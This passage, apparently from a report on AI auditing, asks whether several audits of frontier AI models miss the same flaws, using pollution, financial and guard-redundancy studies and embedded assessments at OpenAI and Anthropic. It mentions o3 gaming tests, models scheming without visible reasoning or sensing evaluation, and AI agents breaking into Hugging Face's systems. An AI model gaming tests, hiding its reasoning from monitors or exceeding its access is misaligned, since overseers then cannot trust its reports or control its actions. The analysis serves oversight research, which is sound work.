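The trial gave each plant one auditor at a time, so it measured miss rates but not the correlation between auditors' misses. However, the incentives it changed could also make auditors miss the same violations, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency gets more work, and every auditor can see this without talking to the others.

A plant that chooses its own auditors can make their misses more correlated. If half of the auditors in a market report every violation and half report none, two auditors assigned at random would both miss a violation about 25% of the time. A plant that wants a clean report would hire two lenient auditors, who would both miss every violation.

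Pressure from the client can have a similar effect even if all auditors are equally honest. Suppose each auditor misses 90% of violations at plants that press hard for a clean report and 40% at other plants. If violations are equally common at both kinds of plant, the average miss rate is 65%, as in Gujarat. A pair of auditors would miss 48.5% of violations, compared with about 42% if their misses were independent. In the difficulty model, a violation is harder for every auditor to report when the client has more to lose.

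Auditors under this pressure may also report similar false figures. Under the old system in Gujarat, 73% of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Two auditors who each invented a figure in that range would appear to confirm each other.

Because the trial was randomised, it is strong evidence that changing auditors' incentives can greatly reduce their miss rates. This is relevant to AI wherever developers choose and pay their auditors, but similar reforms might achieve less. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but often failed to measure it or to report the result, whereas an AI auditor with no reason to please the developer may still be unable to find a flaw. Back-checks would also be harder, because nobody can measure a model's hidden flaws the way an engineer measures particulates. Checkers could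 plant flaws so that they know the right answers, and could repeat an auditor's tests on the same version of the model to at least reveal invented results.

### Joint financial audits

France has required listed companies to have two auditors since 1966. In these joint audits, the two firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single opinion. In two separate audits, each firm would examine all the accounts and reach its own conclusion.

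How two firms divide audit work can have a large effect on how many errors escape. Suppose each firm misses 30% of the errors in the accounts it examines. If both firms separately audit all the accounts and their misses are independent, 9% of errors escape. If they divide the accounts and never look at each other's half, 30% escape, the same as with one firm. If each firm also reviews the other's work and catches a third of the errors the other missed, 20% escape.

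Evidence from France suggests that sharing the work evenly can make an audit worse. *Joint Audits* (2018) reports that joint audits with a more balanced division of work had lower quality and higher fees than unbalanced ones. One of its measures of quality was abnormal accruals, accounting adjustments to profit that a company's circumstances do not seem to explain. An unbalanced joint audit resembles a single audit, so the result is evidence against sharing the work.

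One possible reason is that some errors show only when an auditor compares two parts of the accounts. If the firms divide the parts evenly and at random, the same firm receives both parts about half the time. If one firm does 90% of the work, this happens about 82% of the time.

Studies disagree about whether joint audits cost more. Researchers report in The CFO's *Joint audits* that French companies pay on average 34.9% more for audits than British companies and 61.3% more than Italian ones, after allowing for differences between clients and between audits. The gaps are about 40% and 80% when a French company hires two of the four largest international accounting firms. But the French audit regulator, H3C (2022), describes the evidence as inconclusive because some studies suggest that joint audits are cheaper.

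The results probably conflict partly because researchers make different comparisons. Researchers who compare countries can mistake the effects of other national differences, such as wages or legal liability, for the effect of a second auditor. Comparing listed companies within France avoids this problem, but all of these companies have two auditors, so researchers can only compare different pairs of auditors or different ways of dividing the work.

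Companies also choose their auditors, which makes it hard to compare different pairs of auditors. Richard, Francis and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's joint audit requirement*, found that companies with less family control and more widely spread ownership were more likely to hire a big four firm, and that this pattern was stronger for hiring two. Differences between the companies may therefore explain any difference in the quality of their accounts.

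The measures of audit quality are also indirect, since an unusual accounting adjustment can be legitimate. These measures reflect the combined work of both firms and the company's accountants, so they cannot show whether each auditor missed more errors or whether both missed the same ones. The French studies are therefore weak evidence about correlation between AI audits. But they give a reason to ask how two AI auditors who sign one report divided the work, because each may have examined only half of the model's risks.

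### Sagan's argument against redundancy

Extra protection can also make a system less safe by changing how people behave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could backfire through common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

A common-mode error is a fault in one component that disables the whole system. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) gives the example of a spare aircraft engine, which helps if another engine stops but could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each guard added at a nuclear site might be working for terrorists. The equivalent in AI auditing might be an auditor who leaks the model or details of its dangerous abilities. This danger is separate from the auditors' miss rates and the correlation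 between their misses.

Social shirking means that people do less because they expect others to do the job, which raises each person's miss rate.

Overcompensation means that managers take more risks because they feel safer. In the earlier example, one system in ten has a dangerous flaw, and a fifth of those flaws are invisible to every audit. Going from one audit to three cuts the share of all systems with an undetected flaw from 4% to about 2.1%. But if the developer responds by dropping other precautions and the share of systems with a dangerous flaw rises to 19%, the share with an undetected flaw returns to about 4%, even though the audits work as well as before.

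How much shirking matters depends on how quickly effort falls as guards are added. Sagan's illustration starts with one guard who is 75% effective and assumes each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, considered it more plausible that effectiveness falls by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption, if their failures are otherwise independent.

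| Number of guards | Each falls by 15 points | Each falls by 15% | Each falls by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every column, but adding a sixth makes the force useless in one column and does almost no harm in another. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which curve was right. He suggested using mock attacks to find out, but noted that guards are less likely to shirk when they know they are being tested. Experiments with planted flaws have the same limitation when auditors know they are being studied.

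Bunn also argued that a larger force can cope better with a traitor. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among twenty matters much less. With more guards, a site can also require two people to be present for any critical task.

When Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms, only common-mode error made security backfire by itself. Shirking meant that guards were wasted, and it worsened the effect of common-mode error. On its own, shirking had a mild effect, partly because the simulated managers kept hiring until security recovered. In the model, a force 20% larger than needed has guards who are each 30% less effective, so the whole force is 16% weaker. Doubling the original force makes it 10% stronger. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but they show how a little redundancy could do harm even if more would help.

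### Do people work less carefully when someone else checks?

Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort when working in a group. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people cross-checked an automated system, either alone or with others. Those who shared the task and did not expect individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than those working alone. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as those working alone, and teams did better than individuals.

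Reduced effort alone may not explain the lost benefit. If two people each find 25% fewer failures than they would alone, and their misses are independent, together they should still find more than one person working alone, unless that person finds at least 89% of failures. If people working alone found fewer than that, either the team members tended to miss the same failures or the experiment was too small to detect the remaining benefit.

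Individual feedback may also help explain the Gujarat results, because the back-checks there were second checks that held each auditor responsible for particular errors. A second check can make the first auditor more careful if it exposes their mistakes, but less careful if the two auditors share responsibility for the result.

Cymek (2024) tested double-checking more directly in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E among Fs. They had to move the mouse over an image to sharpen it, so Cymek could record how long they looked and how much of each image they covered.

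In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. The second inspectors did not see what the first had found. Knowing about the other inspection did not measurably reduce effort. People working alone found about 40% of the targets, first inspectors 50% and second inspectors 46%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Together, the two inspectors in a pair found 71% of the targets.

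Cymek notes that this is slightly better than the roughly 64% expected from two independent people performing at the rate of those who worked alone. But the members of pairs did better individually than the people working alone. At the pair members' own rates, two independent inspectors would together have found about 73%, so the partners' misses had a slight positive correlation of roughly 0.07. The pairs therefore exceeded 64% because their members missed less individually, not because they covered each other's blind spots. The partners' computers were not actually connected, so any correlation probably arose because some targets were harder to see than others.

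In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images, then disappeared, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. First inspectors, who knew that their partner would see their marks, may have worked harder than usual.

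Those nine unmarked targets provide some evidence about correlation. Second inspectors missed 66% of them and people working alone missed 64%, so relying on a partner who had missed everything did not noticeably increase the second inspectors' misses. However, each group had only about 20 people, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The second inspectors may also have become suspicious when their partner suddenly stopped marking anything.

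Other studies that Cymek reviews also found loafing. Second readers spent less time on a document and missed more errors if a reliable colleague had already checked it, but not if the colleague was less reliable. In a simulated chemical plant where participants had several tasks at once, second inspectors cut their effort substantially only if they could see the first inspector's results. Pairs in the plant still found more defects than people working alone.

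Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Some studies of mammography found that adding a second radiologist slightly increased the number of cancers detected, while others found no difference in detection or found a large increase in false alarms. These studies did not measure effort, so they cannot show whether the radiologists worked less carefully when paired or missed the same cancers.

The laboratory results are most relevant to AI audits in which a second auditor starts with the first one's report. A trusted report could lead the second auditor to search less and to look in the same places as the first. Participants in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment faced both risks because they began with two AI-written audits. But the laboratory tasks lasted about an hour and had little at stake, while a professional auditor may spend weeks on one model and have a reputation to protect.

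People may also loaf without realising it when their partner is a machine. The Psychologist describes an experiment where people who inspected items alongside a robot looked for defects less attentively than people working alone, although they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. The researchers suggest that these participants looked at the items without fully processing what they saw. If human auditors respond to AI auditors in the same way, planting flaws that the AI auditor misses would show how carefully they read a transcript, but recording how long they spend on it would not.

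## How independent the audits of frontier AI companies are

Frontier AI companies choose their own outside auditors and often pay them, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there. Six of these companies have promised the US government that several groups will check their safety controls.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

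- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

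The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies agreed on with the government's AI task force in December.

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
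| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls and try to convene an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for completing their work. An auditor hired on the last permitted day could start a month before the company has minimum standards for the controls, and the board committee could review compliance before the auditor reports anything.

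Anthropic and OpenAI had already named outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR and three others: Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says these assessments support its commitments under the accord.

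### Why four layers are not four audits

Only the internal controls have to examine the models themselves. The internal team and the external auditor check the controls, and the board committee relies on reports from the other three. A danger that the controls weren't designed to detect can get past all four layers, because the controls would still work as intended, both checks would confirm this, and the board would receive favorable reports from all three sources.

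Suppose a company's controls fail to detect 30% of the dangerous things its models do. In a third of these cases a control has broken, and in the rest the controls work but nobody designed them to detect that behaviour. If the internal team and the external auditor each independently find 80% of broken controls, and the company repairs them, the share that escapes detection falls from 30% to 20.4%. More checks of the same kind could not bring it below 20%. If the external auditor instead examined the models directly and found 60% of what the controls missed after the internal team's findings were repaired, the share would fall to 8.8%.

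Under the accord, auditors can look for gaps in the design of a company's controls, as well as breakdowns, if they and the company interpret its wording broadly. For example, an auditor could plant dangerous behaviour to see whether the controls detect it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the December statement, which says the external auditor's job is to "monitor model safety". That sounds broader than checking controls. Some of the work already planned is broader too. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.

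The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is unlikely to find flaws itself, but it can make OpenAI act on flaws that others report to it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee, so managers can't keep a finding from the board by removing it from the public report.

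### Current practice and the four assurance levels

Most outside assessment of frontier AI companies relied on public information and publicly available products when Brundage and colleagues reviewed it in January 2026. Developers that gave deeper access did so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms were rarely public. These developers could also strongly influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessors published. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on new ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

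They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
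- AAL-3 would require auditors to take still less for granted. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

The levels describe how deep an audit goes, so several shallow audits do not add up to a deep one. If a company's account of its training contains an error, every AAL-1 audit that relies on that account could miss the same flaws. A single auditor who checks the account against the original training records might find some of them.

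Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement as one safeguard against companies shopping for a lenient auditor. If every auditor works under the same terms, a company cannot pick the one that demands the least access or accepts the most company control over publication. But it can still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency. To address auditor quality, they also propose an accreditation programme and an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation for bad work, but only if it detected that work.

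Some of these proposals would make auditors less likely to miss the same flaws, while others would mostly improve each audit separately. The effects in this table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Proposal | Effect on one audit's miss rate | Effect on the correlation between misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper access to models, records and staff | Lowers it | Small if every auditor receives the same material |
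| Less reliance on the company's statements | Lowers it | Lowers it, because one false statement can mislead every auditor |
| Auditors choose their own measures and criteria | Depends on the auditor's skill | Lowers it if auditors choose differently |
| Standard contracts, financial disclosure and cooling-off periods | Lowers it by reducing pressure | Lowers it, because companies press every auditor to overlook the same things |
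| New reviews after major changes | Lowers it | Lowers it, because every earlier audit examined the old version |
| Accreditation | Lowers it | Small, but raises it if accreditation requires one method |
| Standard, automated procedures | Lowers it if the procedures are good | Probably raises it |

Six of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably gain influence if companies adopted the proposals. Auditors have an interest in rules that require deeper audits, though this doesn't make the proposals wrong.

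### Who tested which released models

Several outside bodies examined OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 models in 2025. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI named five testers for o3: METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs, and the US and British government institutes. Asked which risks each had tested, OpenAI said only that they had helped to validate "key risks". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives more detail about the GPT-5 tests, but not their length.

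In another exercise that year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, including o3, and published the results.

| Model | Outside tester | What the tester examined | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | METR | Capabilities | Early versions and launch candidates |
| o3 | Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, US and British institutes | "Key risks" | Early versions and launch candidates |
| o3 and other OpenAI models | Anthropic | Behaviour in simulated high-stakes situations | Released models |
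| Claude models | OpenAI | Behaviour such as resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards | Released models |
| GPT-5 | METR | Length of task the model can complete alone | Early versions |
| GPT-5 | SecureBio | Virology abilities | Early versions, with and without safety measures |
| GPT-5 | Irregular, a security firm | Offensive cybersecurity | Early versions, with and without safety measures |
| GPT-5 | Panel of biology experts | How much the model could help a novice | A version that refuses no requests |

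Most of the named GPT-5 tests examined different risks, so they widened coverage without providing a second check on any one risk. Biological risk was the exception, because both SecureBio and the expert panel examined it. SecureBio gave the model a fixed set of questions, while the experts wrote their own scenarios and judged how useful the answers would be to a novice. A model that did poorly on SecureBio's questions could still have given the experts dangerous help.

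Spreading a few audits across different risks can still make sense. Suppose flaws are equally common in four areas, and an audit misses 40% of the flaws in its own area and all those elsewhere. One audit in each area would miss 40% of all flaws. Four independent audits of the same area would miss fewer than 3% of the flaws there, but 76% of all flaws. A developer should normally cover each serious risk once before paying for second opinions, but it shouldn't describe those four audits of different areas as four layers of protection.

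Two examinations of the same model can emphasise different things, as happened with o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR noticed o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. In the exchange between the two companies, o3 was better aligned than a Claude model, according to VentureBeat. These findings are compatible, because a model can behave well in simulated ethical crises and still cheat on programming tasks. But someone who read only the comparison with Claude might have thought o3 safer than METR's finding suggested.

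Competitors have some advantages as auditors. Anthropic, for example, does not depend on OpenAI for audit fees and would gain commercially if customers lost confidence in OpenAI's models. It also has skilled staff and its own test methods. However, when two companies test each other, each may hesitate to publish a harsh report in case the other does the same. Deeper audits by a competitor are also difficult because developers want to keep their training methods secret from one another.

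OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods rather than run their own tests. It wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, could become if someone retrained it for harm. OpenAI did the retraining itself because few outsiders had the equipment or expertise. Over several weeks, the reviewers read the methods and results and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. Such a review can reveal a poor experiment, but it does not provide a second measurement. If OpenAI's engineers had missed the most effective way to retrain the model, the reviewers would have had to notice this from OpenAI's written account.

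### Auditors inside the companies

The latest assessments give auditors more time and information. "Embedded" auditors work inside the company and use some of its internal systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one arrangement of this kind with OpenAI, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes others at Anthropic.

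| Assessor and company | What the assessor examines | Access | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Six people for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not announced |
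| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Internal models and systems | Not announced |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Six people |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological section of Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow | Not announced |

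Apollo Research and METR come closest to providing a second opinion on the same danger at OpenAI. Both look for misbehaviour that the company's monitors may have missed, and both may be studying the same training run. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, says the assessors have access to the company's largest training run so far, the reinforcement learning stage, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. If the two teams search the same transcripts in different ways, each could find things the other misses, but neither would find a problem that arose only in another run.

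Transluce's work is closer to that of the internal team in the accord, because Transluce mostly examines OpenAI's tests rather than searching its models for flaws. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Their work could improve OpenAI's controls, but it would not necessarily provide another check on a model that had already passed them.

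Infobae reports a dispute over how much Apollo Research can see. Apollo Research's research chief, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that OpenAI had taken the assessment to cover one part of one model's training. Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo Research could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, predicts that Apollo Research will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. The board would then at least know that the audit provides little assurance.

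METR's access at Anthropic is broader, though it excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR had previously reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports. For the 2025 pilot, METR used internal documents, written answers and staff interviews, all provided by Anthropic. A later METR review also considered a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Such material helps an outside reviewer find weak arguments, but it can also lead the reviewer to check what the company has already checked.

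### What the audits have in common

Auditors of the same model usually depend on the same material from its developer. OpenAI gave GPT-5's assessors early versions of the model and a selection of its own test results, to show where the model had improved. Anyone who tested only the early versions would miss a flaw introduced later in training. This risk was smaller for o3, because its testers also received launch candidates. Giving everyone the company's results can save time, but it may also lead all the assessors to focus on abilities that OpenAI already knows about.

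Many assessors also rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. Several organisations read GPT-5's reasoning to look for scheming or deliberate underperformance, and Transluce will read the reasoning of models at OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared the reasoning of their most capable internal models. If a model schemes without writing about it, all these assessors could miss the scheming, much as evaluation awareness can defeat several behavioural tests. One of Apollo Research's four questions is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, which matters to every audit that relies on the chain of thought.

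Short deadlines can raise several auditors' miss rates at once. METR had relatively little time to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini. It also had little time to investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site and eventually had six.

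The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or "missing key details". Other auditors with large collections of transcripts are likely to delegate analysis to agents too. If different auditors use the same models, they may overlook the same evidence, as two runs of one model often did in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment.

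Restrictions on talking to staff can also cause several assessors to miss the same problem. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees. If the one engineer who knows about a problem is not on the list, all four could miss it. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

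A developer that can block auditors' reports can keep the findings of any number of audits from the public, however different their methods. In 2025, OpenAI's contracts required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing. Its newer agreements are less restrictive. Apollo Research says OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce controls its own report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge the redactions Anthropic requires. SecureBio, which has a lower level of access at Anthropic, needs approval to publish.

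Some assessors also have a history with the company they assess or work for several companies. Apollo Research previously worked with OpenAI to test training meant to prevent scheming. That experience should help it find problems, but the two organisations may have come to share assumptions about what scheming looks like. METR now has a team at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so if its methods fail to detect some kind of flaw, it could miss that flaw at both companies.

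### Who chooses and pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment depends on their findings. A paid assessor may still want to be hired again, so this rule removes only part of the incentive to please the company. Some assessors decline payment, including Transluce, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs of its work. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

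Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Accenture is far too large to depend on one client, but a partnership of that size could still make it reluctant to publish damaging findings.

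Goodfire has a different potential conflict. According to a press report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An auditor that might sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

A developer can choose a sympathetic auditor even if the auditor refuses payment. Anthropic and OpenAI both decide who examines them, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, officially to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also influences what outsiders look for. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. If assessors keep to those four areas, they may all overlook risks outside them.

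### Common standards or varied methods

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single test method. The companies have instead agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. OpenAI says embedded assessments currently have no standards.

Common standards would make audits easier to compare. One clean report may come from six weeks with a handful of models, and another from months of access to internal systems. Readers need to know these conditions to judge how much weight to give either report. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Researchers could also start to measure how often two auditors miss the same flaws if the auditors tested the same version of a model, recorded which version it was, and described the flaws they found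 in the same way.

Standards also make it harder for a company to bargain for an easy audit, and they can stop a careless auditor from skipping an important test. These are good reasons to require a minimum set of tests.

If every auditor follows the same test plan, they may all miss any danger it leaves out, just as separately written programs shared faults from their common specification. The risk is greater if the companies write the standards, since their engineers may use the same list of dangers to design the controls. Developers can also train models to pass a test they know is coming. Anthropic argued in its report on its tests of OpenAI's models, quoted by VentureBeat, that no single research team can explore all the useful ways to test a model.

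Suppose a standard test finds 60% of flaws, and always the same ones. Two auditors who spend all their time on it will together miss 40%. If each instead runs a shorter version that finds the same 45% of flaws, then independently finds a quarter of the rest by other methods, each will miss about 41% alone, slightly more than with the full test, but together they will miss only about 31%.

Standardising contracts, access and reporting carries less of this risk than standardising tests, because auditors can still search in different ways. Brundage and colleagues similarly want a standard process and report structure, but they also want auditors to choose specific methods, define their own criteria and change the scope when they discover something unexpected. How much of an audit to standardise depends partly on which flaws are most dangerous. A thorough standard test works well for known dangers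 that auditors might otherwise check carelessly, but only auditors with the time and freedom to depart from it are likely to find dangers that nobody has listed.
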